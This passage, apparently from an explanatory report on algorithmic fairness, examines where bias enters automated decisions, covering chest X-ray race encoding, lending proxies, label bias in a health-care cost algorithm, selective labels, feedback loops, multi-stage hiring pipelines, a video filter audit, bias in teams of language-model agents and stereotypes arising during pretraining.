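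These findings show that models can detect race, but the evidence that diagnostic models use it is weaker. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a model to detect disease, then tested how well a second model could predict race from the first model's internal numbers. The AUC was only about 0.64, or 0.62 on X-rays from a different hospital. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC at the different hospital to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis, but it did not change the AUC at the hospital that had supplied the training data.

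*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, suggests that the cause may lie elsewhere. The researchers tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None showed a statistically significant difference between racial groups in how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones. But when the same threshold was applied to everyone, the groups' false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital (median difference 12 percentage points) and 54 at the other (median 6). The pattern also appeared when the part of the model that processes images had random, untrained weights. Two groups can have equally good rankings but different error rates if one group's scores are higher overall.

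Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining anything, although they did not test that remedy. A hospital can do this only if it knows its patients' race. Deleting race from the records would leave the signal in the images and prevent the hospital from detecting the disparity.

The same problem arises in lending. Many lenders separate the staff who build models from the staff who test them, and let only the testers see demographic data. One engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed, the builders were told to change it but weren't allowed to see the analysis, so they didn't know what to change.

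### What remains after every flagged decision is corrected

A more ambitious repair is to look for the individual decisions that a protected attribute changed, and reverse them. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried this on the Adult data. Barach trained a simple scoring model and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a job applicant. The model used sex, race and whether the person was over 40, along with education, weekly hours and type of employer. Barach then set sex, race and age group to the advantaged group's values, scored each person again and flagged the decisions that changed, which were 8% of the total.

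The model's original decisions had an impact ratio of 0.078 for sex and 0.386 for race. Correcting all the flagged decisions raised these to 0.449 and 0.582, both still far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. On the COMPAS data about defendants, the same procedure raised the ratio for race from 0.645 to 0.703.

Barach attributes the remaining disparity to the features labelled as merit. Education and working hours are correlated with sex and race, so they still produce different scores for the groups after the audit has neutralised the protected attributes. Deleting the protected attributes and retraining could well leave a larger disparity than neutralising them does, because the weights on hours and education could then absorb part of the deleted attributes' effect, as the weight on career gaps did.

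The improvement is also less attractive than it looks from the ratios, because much of it came from accepting fewer men. The correction turned rejections into acceptances in only 0.9% of all decisions. The rest of the flagged decisions, about 7% of all decisions, must have been acceptances that it turned into rejections. The reported figures imply that women's acceptance rate rose from roughly 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's fell from about 18% to 8%.

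The remaining gap may not all be bias. In the census records, 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men earned more than $50,000, a ratio of 0.36, so the corrected decisions were more even than the incomes the model was trained to predict. An employer could argue that it is fair to reward education. A critic could reply that unpaid care work limits many women's paid hours, so a model that rewards long hours penalises them for doing that work.

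### When a proxy is also a good predictor

Credit scores differ between racial groups, but they also help to predict who will repay. Whether they count as a racial proxy depends on how the term is defined, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, observes that the definition is "far from obvious".

Sharma describes a definition from work at the US Federal Reserve that counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its correlation with group membership. Under this definition, a credit score that still helps predict repayment among people of the same race is not a proxy, however strongly it correlates with race. Sharma objects that whether a feature counts as a proxy then depends on the outcome the lender wants to predict, and that the definition ignores how much the feature reveals about group membership.

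The case for keeping such a feature is that it measures something the lender legitimately needs to know. Lenders generally accept credit scores for this reason. Keeping them does not reduce accuracy, but it leaves the disparity in place. One institution interviewed by Black and colleagues regarded a model as low-risk if its predicted default rates for each group were no worse than the historical ones, thereby accepting whatever had produced the historical rates.

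The case for removing a near-perfect substitute for a protected attribute is that the attribute itself is off limits even when it is informative. EU law comes close to this position for a narrow class of proxies. Weerts and colleagues explain that a decision-maker generally can't justify using a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex, however well it predicts.

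Removing a flagged feature does reduce accuracy. Sharma trained a model to predict from Californian census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With B set at 3, the test flagged education, because people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately from the census category "some other race". Education would have passed with B at 19. Without education, the model's AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887, which means it would correctly rank about nine fewer of every 1,000 pairs of one higher and one lower earner.

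People disagree about whether that is a lot. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that modellers would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, and asked why they wouldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

Adjusting a revealing feature is a compromise between keeping it and removing it. A lender worried that length of credit history reveals age could cap it at some number of years, so that very long histories no longer stand out. Sharma automates this with a second model that uses each person's other features to shift their value up or down until no region is so revealing. In the Californian data, one version kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that removal would have lost, depending on how strongly it adjusted. At a middle setting, the group's share in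 the most revealing region fell from 29% to 16%, and the model kept about 77% of the benefit of using education. Adding random noise to the feature lost much more accuracy for the same reduction.

These results measure how much a feature reveals and how well the model predicts. They don't establish that the gap in outcomes between the groups narrowed, and the other features could maintain it. Training the adjuster also requires data on race or sex, which many lenders believe the law forbids them to use in building a model. Sharma acknowledges that the legality is unsettled. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach and defines a set of admissible prices that avoid proxy discrimination. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on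 how much proxy power a variable may have.

US lending rules have moved the other way. In April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that removes disparate impact from its main regulation on equal credit, effective 21 July, according to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reproduces the new wording, which covers neutral criteria only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. A proxy that a model picked up in training without the lender's knowledge would seem to fall outside that wording. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the rule doesn't affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

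## How can the thing a model is trained to predict hide bias?

A lender or employer who removed every proxy from the features could still end up with a biased model, because the label itself may be skewed. An organisation usually wants to predict a *target* it can't record directly, such as how ill a patient is, how good an employee will be, or whether a defendant will commit another crime. It instead trains the model to predict a label that is easier to collect, such as medical bills, a supervisor's rating or an arrest.

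*Label bias* is measurement bias in the label, which misrepresents the target more for one group than for another. Jacobs and Wallach argued in 2021 that many fairness failures come from such mismatches between label and target, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). A mismatch can look harmless when the label is chosen. Coston (2026) gives an example in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Britain's welfare department wanted to find fraudulent claims, but fraud depends on the claimant's intent, which is hard to establish. The department's label was instead whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which also covers honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors differed systematically by age and disability, among other characteristics.

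### A model that passes every test

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to patients who need it, and it trains a model to predict which patients will have high costs in the following year. Everyone with high costs needed the care, but some ill people in group B struggle to get to a doctor, so their costs stay low. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
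| Need extra care (target) | 200 | 300 |
| High costs (label) | 200 | 200 |
| Selected by the model | 200 | 200 |
| Need care but not selected | 0 | 100 |

The model predicts the label perfectly for both groups, so its accuracy is 100% and its false positive and false discovery rates are zero. It selects 20% of each group, which gives an impact ratio of 1. But it misses none of the patients in group A who need care and a third of those in group B, because the label leaves them out.

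Testing on new patients wouldn't reveal the problem if the hospital took their labels from the same billing system. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, since this one already predicts cost without error.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this problem in a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were applying such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

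The researchers studied records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to calculate a risk score. It did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

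Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. Comparing average scores would not have revealed this, because the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, even though Black patients had an average of 1.9 active illnesses and white patients 1.2.

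The bias came from the label, total medical spending. The tool looked fair when judged against spending, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less than white patients. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggested that other barriers explained the gap, such as transport, work and child care, along with discrimination and distrust of doctors. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of spending would understate how ill Black patients were. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the tool would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use.

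The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5% with the cut-off at the 97th percentile, comes from a simulation. The simulation repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. No trained model achieved this rise, though it is sometimes taken as the effect of changing the label. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a working model would have to predict.

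To test the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same features and changed only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
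| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it ranked as highest risk. It also made the model worse at forecasting spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

Doctors had done little to compensate. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

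The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index combining cost and health, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

These findings depended on unusual access. With only the scores, the researchers would have seen two similar averages, and with the bills as well, they would have concluded that the tool was fair. The medical records let them detect the disparity, and knowing the features and the label let them locate its cause. Outsiders who study commercial algorithms rarely have all this information and usually have to guess at the mechanism.

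### What has happened since

In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to stop using the tool its Optum business supplied or show that there was no problem. The company defended its product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The researchers offered to help remove bias from other health-care algorithms for free, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

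Later work has looked for ways to catch a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the choice between costs and chronic conditions as labels, and reports that 1,024 patient records were enough to identify the less biased one. But the method can only choose among outcomes that somebody has recorded.

Coston proposes a test that needs no record of the target and checks whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. In an admissions example, the test showed that a model predicted acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race. The test would probably not have caught the bias in the health-care tool, because the tool's scores were so similar on average for Black and white patients that they predicted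 race poorly.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same health-care programme to study the choice of features. When the label is biased, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label and worsen predictions of the target. For example, if people who live far from a hospital use less care, adding distance as a feature helps to predict their bills but makes them look healthier than they are.

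Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable. That is well supported for health, where diagnoses and blood tests can replace medical bills as the label, but less convincing for crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that an organisation could measure but doesn't, such as detailed health needs, from those that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour. A court that distrusts arrest records therefore has no direct measure to use instead. Even in health care, the necessary checks may not be happening. Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than the governance needed to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing.

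### Outcomes that nobody sees

A label can also be missing. An employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose the call centre hires 80 of 100 applicants from group A, and 64 of them do well. It hires 50 of 100 from group B, and 40 do well. The success rate among those hired is 80% in both groups, which looks even-handed, but it leaves out the 20 applicants from group A and the 50 from group B whom the call centre turned away.

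If none of the rejected applicants would have done well, the employer wrongly rejected no suitable applicants in either group. If all of them would have done well, it wrongly rejected 20 of 84 suitable applicants in group A (24%) and 50 of 90 in group B (56%). The true rates could be anywhere in between, so we can't tell from the records which group fared worse, or whether either did. Only the impact ratio doesn't depend on how the rejected applicants would have done.

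*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers every plausible set of missing outcomes and gives a range instead of a single number. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the more ambitious option of training a second model to fill in the missing outcomes. That model has to learn from the people who were accepted, who may differ from those who weren't. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains when this is safe. Broadly, the best possible model of the selected people also holds for everyone else if the features it uses account for any link between selection and the outcome. That condition fails if, for example, a judge also reacts to a defendant's manner in court and nobody records the reaction.

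### Decisions that produce the next labels

When an organisation retrains a model on the results of its own decisions, an early error can sustain itself. This is a *feedback loop*.

Suppose a benefits office can investigate 100 claimants a month, and 10% of claimants in both the north and the south of a city are committing fraud. By chance, its records begin with six cases from the north and four from the south. If the office divides its investigations in proportion to recorded cases, it investigates 60 claimants in the north and 40 in the south. It finds six more cases in the north and four more in the south, which seems to confirm the original split. If it instead investigates only in the district with more recorded cases, the totals are 16 to 4 after one month and 26 to 4 after two. A model trained on those totals would learn that most fraud occurs in the north.

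The office could detect the error by dividing cases by visits, which gives 10% in every area it visits. To do this, it must record the visits where it finds no cases and keep visiting the south.

Real records often have this weakness. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, learned from past investigations. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) write in *How to be fair?* that the data behind the fraud model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal relied heavily on tips from citizens. They think it plausible that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals who had done the same thing.

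Decisions can also change the people they concern. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of a single parent who wins a scholarship, works fewer hours, gets better grades and so has a better chance of admission to law school. Records would show that this parent did well, but not how an equally able parent who didn't win the scholarship would have done with the same help.

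### Wrong labels or missing people?

An organisation that distrusts its records needs to know whether the labels are wrong or some people are missing, because the two problems need different fixes. Favier and colleagues worked out how far an organisation can tell them apart using only the biased records. In their model, label bias changes some people's recorded outcomes, and selection bias drops some people from the records. They assume the chance of either depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

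One of their invented datasets has 100 job candidates:

| Degree | Men recorded as successful | Women recorded as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

If men and women with the same degree would succeed equally often in a fair world, the table is consistent with label bias. Women's success rate is two-thirds of men's at each degree level, which is what we would see if someone had recorded a third of the successful women as failures.

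If we assume instead that men and women would succeed equally often overall, label bias can no longer explain the records. No man with a bachelor's degree has a recorded success and no man with a doctorate has a recorded failure, so there is no sign that anyone altered the men's labels, and their true success rate is 45 of 63, or 71%. Among women with doctorates, 67% have a recorded success, so at least 67% of women's true successes must have been recorded as successes. Ten of the 37 women have a recorded success, so at most 15 of them, or 41%, truly succeeded, which is well below the men's 71%.

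Selection bias does fit this second assumption, because the table could arise if unsuccessful women were 6.75 times as likely as successful women to be in the records. Favier and colleagues proved that if the two groups' true success rates are equal, some pattern of missing people will fit any data. The same 100 records are therefore consistent with both mislabelled women and missing women, and we need outside knowledge to tell which explanation is right.

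A wrong guess can make the repair miss its mark. If missing records have hurt only one group, the correct model will still show a gap in selection rates when an engineer tests it on those records. An engineer who keeps adjusting until the gap disappears has gone past the correct model. (The proofs assume that errors don't depend on features such as a person's degree, which real errors often do.)

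Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, are more optimistic about detection. They deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets, then tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Removing members of a disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers commonly suppose, while wrong labels combined with strong proxies did much more harm. They also propose ways to detect each problem without outside data, which they call a proof of concept. If Favier and colleagues are right, such methods can point to possible bias but can't always establish whether it is there.

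*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) traces a model's mistakes back to the training records that contributed most to them, and tests this on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The method needs some correct labels to identify those mistakes. In the hospital example, the test labels shared the flaw, so there would be no mistakes to trace.

Missing features can also look like label bias. When Amazon's hiring model penalised CVs containing the word "women's", most people blamed prejudiced past decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that the model may instead have lacked some job-relevant information that was correlated with sex, and used sex as a proxy for it.

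One study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. A model trained on the text of the applications scored the female version of an application about 0.64 points higher than an otherwise identical male version, with a margin of error of 0.56. Models that also had better information about applicants' past academic performance showed almost no such difference. This suggests that the officers' scores were not biased, and that the text-based model had used sex as a substitute for information it lacked.

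## Why is it hard to say which part of a system caused the bias?

The call centre's model only selects applicants for interview. Before it runs, an advertising platform determines who sees the vacancy, and afterwards a manager decides whom to hire. A disparity in who gets hired could come from any of these steps or from how they interact.

### When every part passes its own test

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. The model invites 800 from group A and 680 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.85. The manager then hires 400 of the 800 and 289 of the 680, or 50% and 42.5%, again a ratio of 0.85. Each step clears the four-fifths threshold, but over the whole process the employer hires 40% of group A and 28.9% of group B, a ratio of 0.72, which is below the threshold. The ratios multiply, so a third step with the same ratio would lower the total to 0.61.

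In that example each step at least shows a small disparity of its own. Sometimes none of them does. Suppose the employer gives 100 people from each group a typing test and a spelling test, and requires a pass in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the typing test | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the spelling test | 50 | 50 |
| Pass both | 50 | 25 |

Each test has an impact ratio of 1. In group A, the same 50 people pass both tests. In group B, the two results are independent, so only half of those who pass one test also pass the other. The impact ratio for passing both tests is therefore 0.5.

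Which test looks biased depends on which one the employer gives first. If the typing test comes first and only those who pass go on to spelling, all 50 remaining members of group A pass the spelling test but only 25 of the 50 from group B do, so the spelling test looks badly biased. If the employer reverses the order, the typing test looks biased instead. Dropping either test would remove the disparity.

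Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied this kind of problem in general. They mostly use an individual definition of fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances. In one of their examples, an employer and a grocery delivery service compete for a single online advertising space. Suppose the employer bids for each of two equally qualified people 80% of the time. The grocer bids for the first person 60% of the time and for the second 10% of the time, and wins whenever both bid. The first person then sees the job advert 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8) and the second 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The employer treated them identically, and the grocer may have had an ordinary commercial reason to prefer one of them.

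Dwork and Ilvento proved that, apart from trivial cases, this can happen with any two tasks and any rule for settling ties. They also found a fix, in which the platform picks one advertiser at random and applies only that advertiser's rule. If each advertiser has an even chance, both people see the job advert 40% of the time. But the platform shows fewer adverts this way, because it shows nothing when the chosen advertiser doesn't want that person.

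An employer that tries to correct the disparity on its own may not reach the women who were left out. Suppose it notices that too few women see its advert and bids more for women, while a rival is bidding heavily for new mothers. Because the rival still outbids it for new mothers, the employer's extra bids mostly reach women without young children. The totals for men and women even out, but new mothers still don't see the advert, and the employer probably has no record of who is a parent.

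Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing a system's components separately can't reliably show whether the whole system is fair. Combining decisions can even create a disparity between groups that they consider a technicality. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of admission to a college, while in another group half have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the averages are equal. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of the first group get at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of the second, even though individuals' chances are closer together than they were with one college.

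### Why the final figures don't identify the stage

In the first hiring example, the ratios could be multiplied together. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same holds for people who are qualified for the job if the first stage is fair to those who would do the job well. But the people who choose interviewees may only be trying to be fair to those with good CVs. Someone who would do the job well but never had advice on writing a CV counts as unqualified at that stage. If such people are more common in one group, the pipeline can be unfair even when each stage is fair by its own standard.

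Bower and colleagues give an example in which a company has 100 applicants, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority group. Applicants from both groups are equally likely to be qualified. The company interviews 20 people and hires two.

| Minority's chance relative to the majority's | Interviewed: majority, minority | Expected hires: majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Three times at interview, equal at hiring | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
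| Equal at interview, three times at hiring | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Three times at interview, a third at hiring | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |

The hires are identical in the first two rows, so someone who saw only the hires couldn't tell which stage had favoured the minority. The last row is more worrying for an auditor because two opposite distortions cancel out, and the hires match the groups' shares of the applicants exactly.

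Where a disparity arises still matters for correcting it, because a later stage can't always make up for an earlier one. If only one or two minority candidates reach the interview, even hiring all of them may not produce a fair result.

### When one stage sets the terms for the next

In these examples, each person's chances at the second stage don't depend on who else got through the first. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) drops that assumption. In its example, a company chooses a team and later promotes the best performer, so each person's chance of promotion depends on who else is on the team.

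Dwork and colleagues prove that a pipeline with only two stages can be arbitrarily unfair, even if each stage is fair by itself. In their proof, a company divides everyone into teams and picks one team at random, so everyone has an equal chance of being picked. It then gives every member of that team full marks if it is one particular team, and zero if it is any other. This second stage treats everyone within a team alike, but two equally able people on different teams can get opposite results.

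That company is clearly acting in bad faith, but the same thing can happen with good intentions. Suppose a company wants to support its talented minority employees and puts them on the same team, while spreading talented majority employees across the others. The minority employees now compete with one another for promotion. In one worked example, two people with a qualification score of 0.8 share a team, and each has a 35% chance of promotion. A third person with the same score has weaker colleagues and a 57% chance. Even someone with a score of 0.6 on the weaker team has a 36% chance.

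The company could instead put its talented minority employees on different teams. They would then stand out when it chose whom to promote, but they would lose money if it based bonuses on each team's average performance. The harm comes from combining the team policy with the pay policy, and the company could remove it by changing either.

Dwork and colleagues also show that naive audits, such as comparing the average quality or average score of teams, cannot uncover systematic unfairness of this kind. A malicious company could exploit this by placing each minority employee alongside a slightly stronger majority colleague. The researchers propose choosing teams in a way that stays fair under every later policy in a specified set. Whoever designs the first stage then needs to know what the second stage might do, which may be hard to find out if another organisation runs it.

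### A hiring pipeline in Barcelona

Records from every stage should help to locate a disparity, but organisations often don't keep them. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from between 2017 and 2022. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into search terms and runs them on TalentClue, a commercial platform. The analyst then picks a shortlist from the resulting profiles, and the employer makes the final choice.

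Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agency doesn't systematically collect results after the shortlist, so the figure for hires deserves some caution. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.76. There was no such gap in part-time or low-paid jobs.

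Galdón-Clavell names three possible sources of the bias: the mix of candidates, the platform's filters and the analysts' judgement. The audit could not separate them because the vendor did not disclose how its platform matches and ranks people, and nobody recorded whether analysts used the platform's sex and age filters, which search terms they entered or which profiles the search left out.

The gap might also have arisen without anyone considering sex. Most of the agency's highly educated candidates were women. The agency shortlisted people with higher education about 40% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. To test that explanation, the auditor would have needed data on skills and experience that the agency's records lacked.

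People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but were effectively absent from the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have deleted their records while cleaning the data. In the last case, the agency's service might not have excluded them.

### Testing each stage of a video filter

An auditor with access to a system's intermediate steps can test each one directly. Subasi and Chudziak (2026) did this in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* with a published system that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. They rebuilt the system from its published description and code because the original processed data was not available.

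The system transcribes a clip's speech, reads any text on the screen and joins the two into one string. It keeps the first 64 *word pieces*, the fragments into which language models split text, and discards the rest. One neural network, the text branch, processes the kept pieces, and another processes the video frames. A final layer combines their outputs into a decision on whether to flag the clip.

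Subasi and Chudziak compared languages on 790 clips. Of these, 482 were Vietnamese and 234 were English, and the software could not identify a language in the other 74.

| Stage | Result | Clips available |
|---|---|---|
| Text limit | A typical Vietnamese clip keeps 57.4% of its text, an English one 76.2% (significant) | 790 |
| Text branch | A simple model can recover the language from the branch's output (significant) | 790 |
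| Video branch | The same test does no better than chance | 790 |
| Decision | The false positive rate is 9.9% for Vietnamese, 8.7% for English and 16.7% for unidentified clips (not significant) | 200 |

The last row counts only clips that the system should not flag. There were 142 in Vietnamese, 46 in English and only 12 in the unidentified group. The system wrongly flagged two of those 12, and one more or one fewer mistake would have changed the rate by about eight percentage points. The test therefore can't show whether the final decisions are fair.

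The earlier results are firmer, but they are not evidence of unfair decisions. A network that processes text in two languages will naturally produce different outputs for each. The unequal text limit is a more plausible problem, since the model receives less of a Vietnamese clip's content, though it may work well enough on shortened text that this doesn't matter. Retraining the system with a higher limit would have tested this directly, but Subasi and Chudziak did not do so.

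Even the cause of the unequal cut is uncertain. The researchers attribute it to the way the software splits words, because Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character. But going by the shares in the table, a typical Vietnamese clip has about 111 pieces, roughly a third more than the 84 or so in a typical English clip, so Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the amount of text, but that doesn't show the amounts were equal.

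Researchers tried to locate the source of the gap in decisions with an *ablation*, removing one input at a time and rerunning the system. If the gap disappears when an input is removed, that input may be the cause. Removing the speech or the on-screen text made little difference. Replacing the video with blank frames eliminated the gap, but only because the system then flagged every clip. The false positive rate was 100% for all groups, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 74.7%, the share of clips that should be flagged. Because the system no longer distinguished between clips, the ablation could not show whether the video was responsible for the gap. The original gap may also have been due to chance.

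### A team of AI agents that agrees on a biased answer

A disparity can also pass through a stage that appears to have no access to the protected attribute. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested teams of language models on 120 real emergency-department cases. Each team was five copies of one model. The copies first assessed the patient independently, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading one another's assessments. A final step combined the results into one decision.

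The researchers tried five models and four team structures. In the *shared pool*, every agent read all the others. In the *ring*, each agent read its two neighbours, and in the *chain*, each read only the agent before it. In the *hub*, one central agent read the other four, and those four read only the central agent. They ran each case as a counterfactual test, describing the patient as Black in one version and white in another and changing nothing else.

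In all 20 combinations of model and structure, the teams gave the Black version more urgent treatment than the white version on average, as the agents had done when they answered alone. Discussion can correct an isolated mistake by one agent, but here the agents shared a tendency. In one case, three of the five agents rated the Black version a level more urgent, and the other two did the same after the first round of discussion.

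The gaps were small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level urgency scale. A gap of 0.05 is like moving one patient in 20 by one level. Wang and colleagues still consider the gaps harmful, because emergency departments have limited staff and a patient's race label doesn't change the need for care.

The researchers removed every mention of race from the text that the final step received, but no gap changed by more than about 0.02, and there was no consistent improvement. By then, race had already affected the urgency ratings, test orders and admission recommendations that the final step combined. Telling the final step to ignore demographics didn't help either. Telling every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

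Reading the agents' reasons would not have revealed the problem. In an extra experiment, two of the models wrote an explanation for every assessment. The urgency rating differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

The researchers had more success when they gave each of the five agents a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. In the shared pool, the gap between the agent that saw the Black patient and the one that saw the white patient was 67% to 94% smaller by the last round than the gap in the ordinary teams' decisions. In the chain, where the agents never combine their five views, a gap remained for two models and grew for the other three.

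These percentages measure different things. For the ordinary teams, the gap is between final decisions about two versions of a patient. The mixed team makes only one decision, which doesn't depend on the patient's actual race, so the researchers had to measure disagreement within the team instead. A simpler repair also worked: removing race from the text before any agent read it. This guaranteed a gap of zero in the experiment and barely changed accuracy, whereas hiding race at the end of the pipeline failed. Real records, however, could still contain proxies for race.

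Wang and colleagues also report that every model has some structure that amplifies its bias, and that the structure differs from model to model. This claim is less convincing. The agents give their first answers before any discussion, so the team structure cannot affect them. Yet for Mistral, one of the models, the gap in first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. Chance variation of that size could easily produce the apparent differences between structures. The disparity favoured the Black version in 57 of 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three, so its direction is much better supported.

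### Bias that arrives with a pretrained model

Most organisations start with a *pretrained* language model, which has learned to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, instead of training one from scratch. The model's developer has usually trained it further to follow instructions (*post-training*), and the organisation may then *fine-tune* it on its own examples. A bias in the finished product could come from any of these stages. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the source and impact of such biases are poorly understood.

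*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the stage at which stereotypes appear. It tested more than 780 copies of models that developers had saved throughout training and published. The tests pair sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence using "diligent" instead of "lazy". The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

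In one model, OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, around the time the model acquired basic language skills. Later training changed it little. The model's preferences also tended to match how often the words appeared together in its training text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, which an organisation that buys a finished model can't do.

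Some evidence suggests that a repair can also be passed on. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that weight changes that reduced stereotyping in a pretrained model also worked when researchers added them to its fine-tuned versions. If that holds more widely, a developer could correct the original model once instead of repairing every product built on it.

Tracing the bias further back, to a particular part of the training data, is harder. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but it moved the race score up on one test and down on the other. The comparison included only one model per mixture, so some of the apparent effects of the data may be due to chance. In a separate set of ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used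 in training, the overall score on one test varied by 3.94 percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

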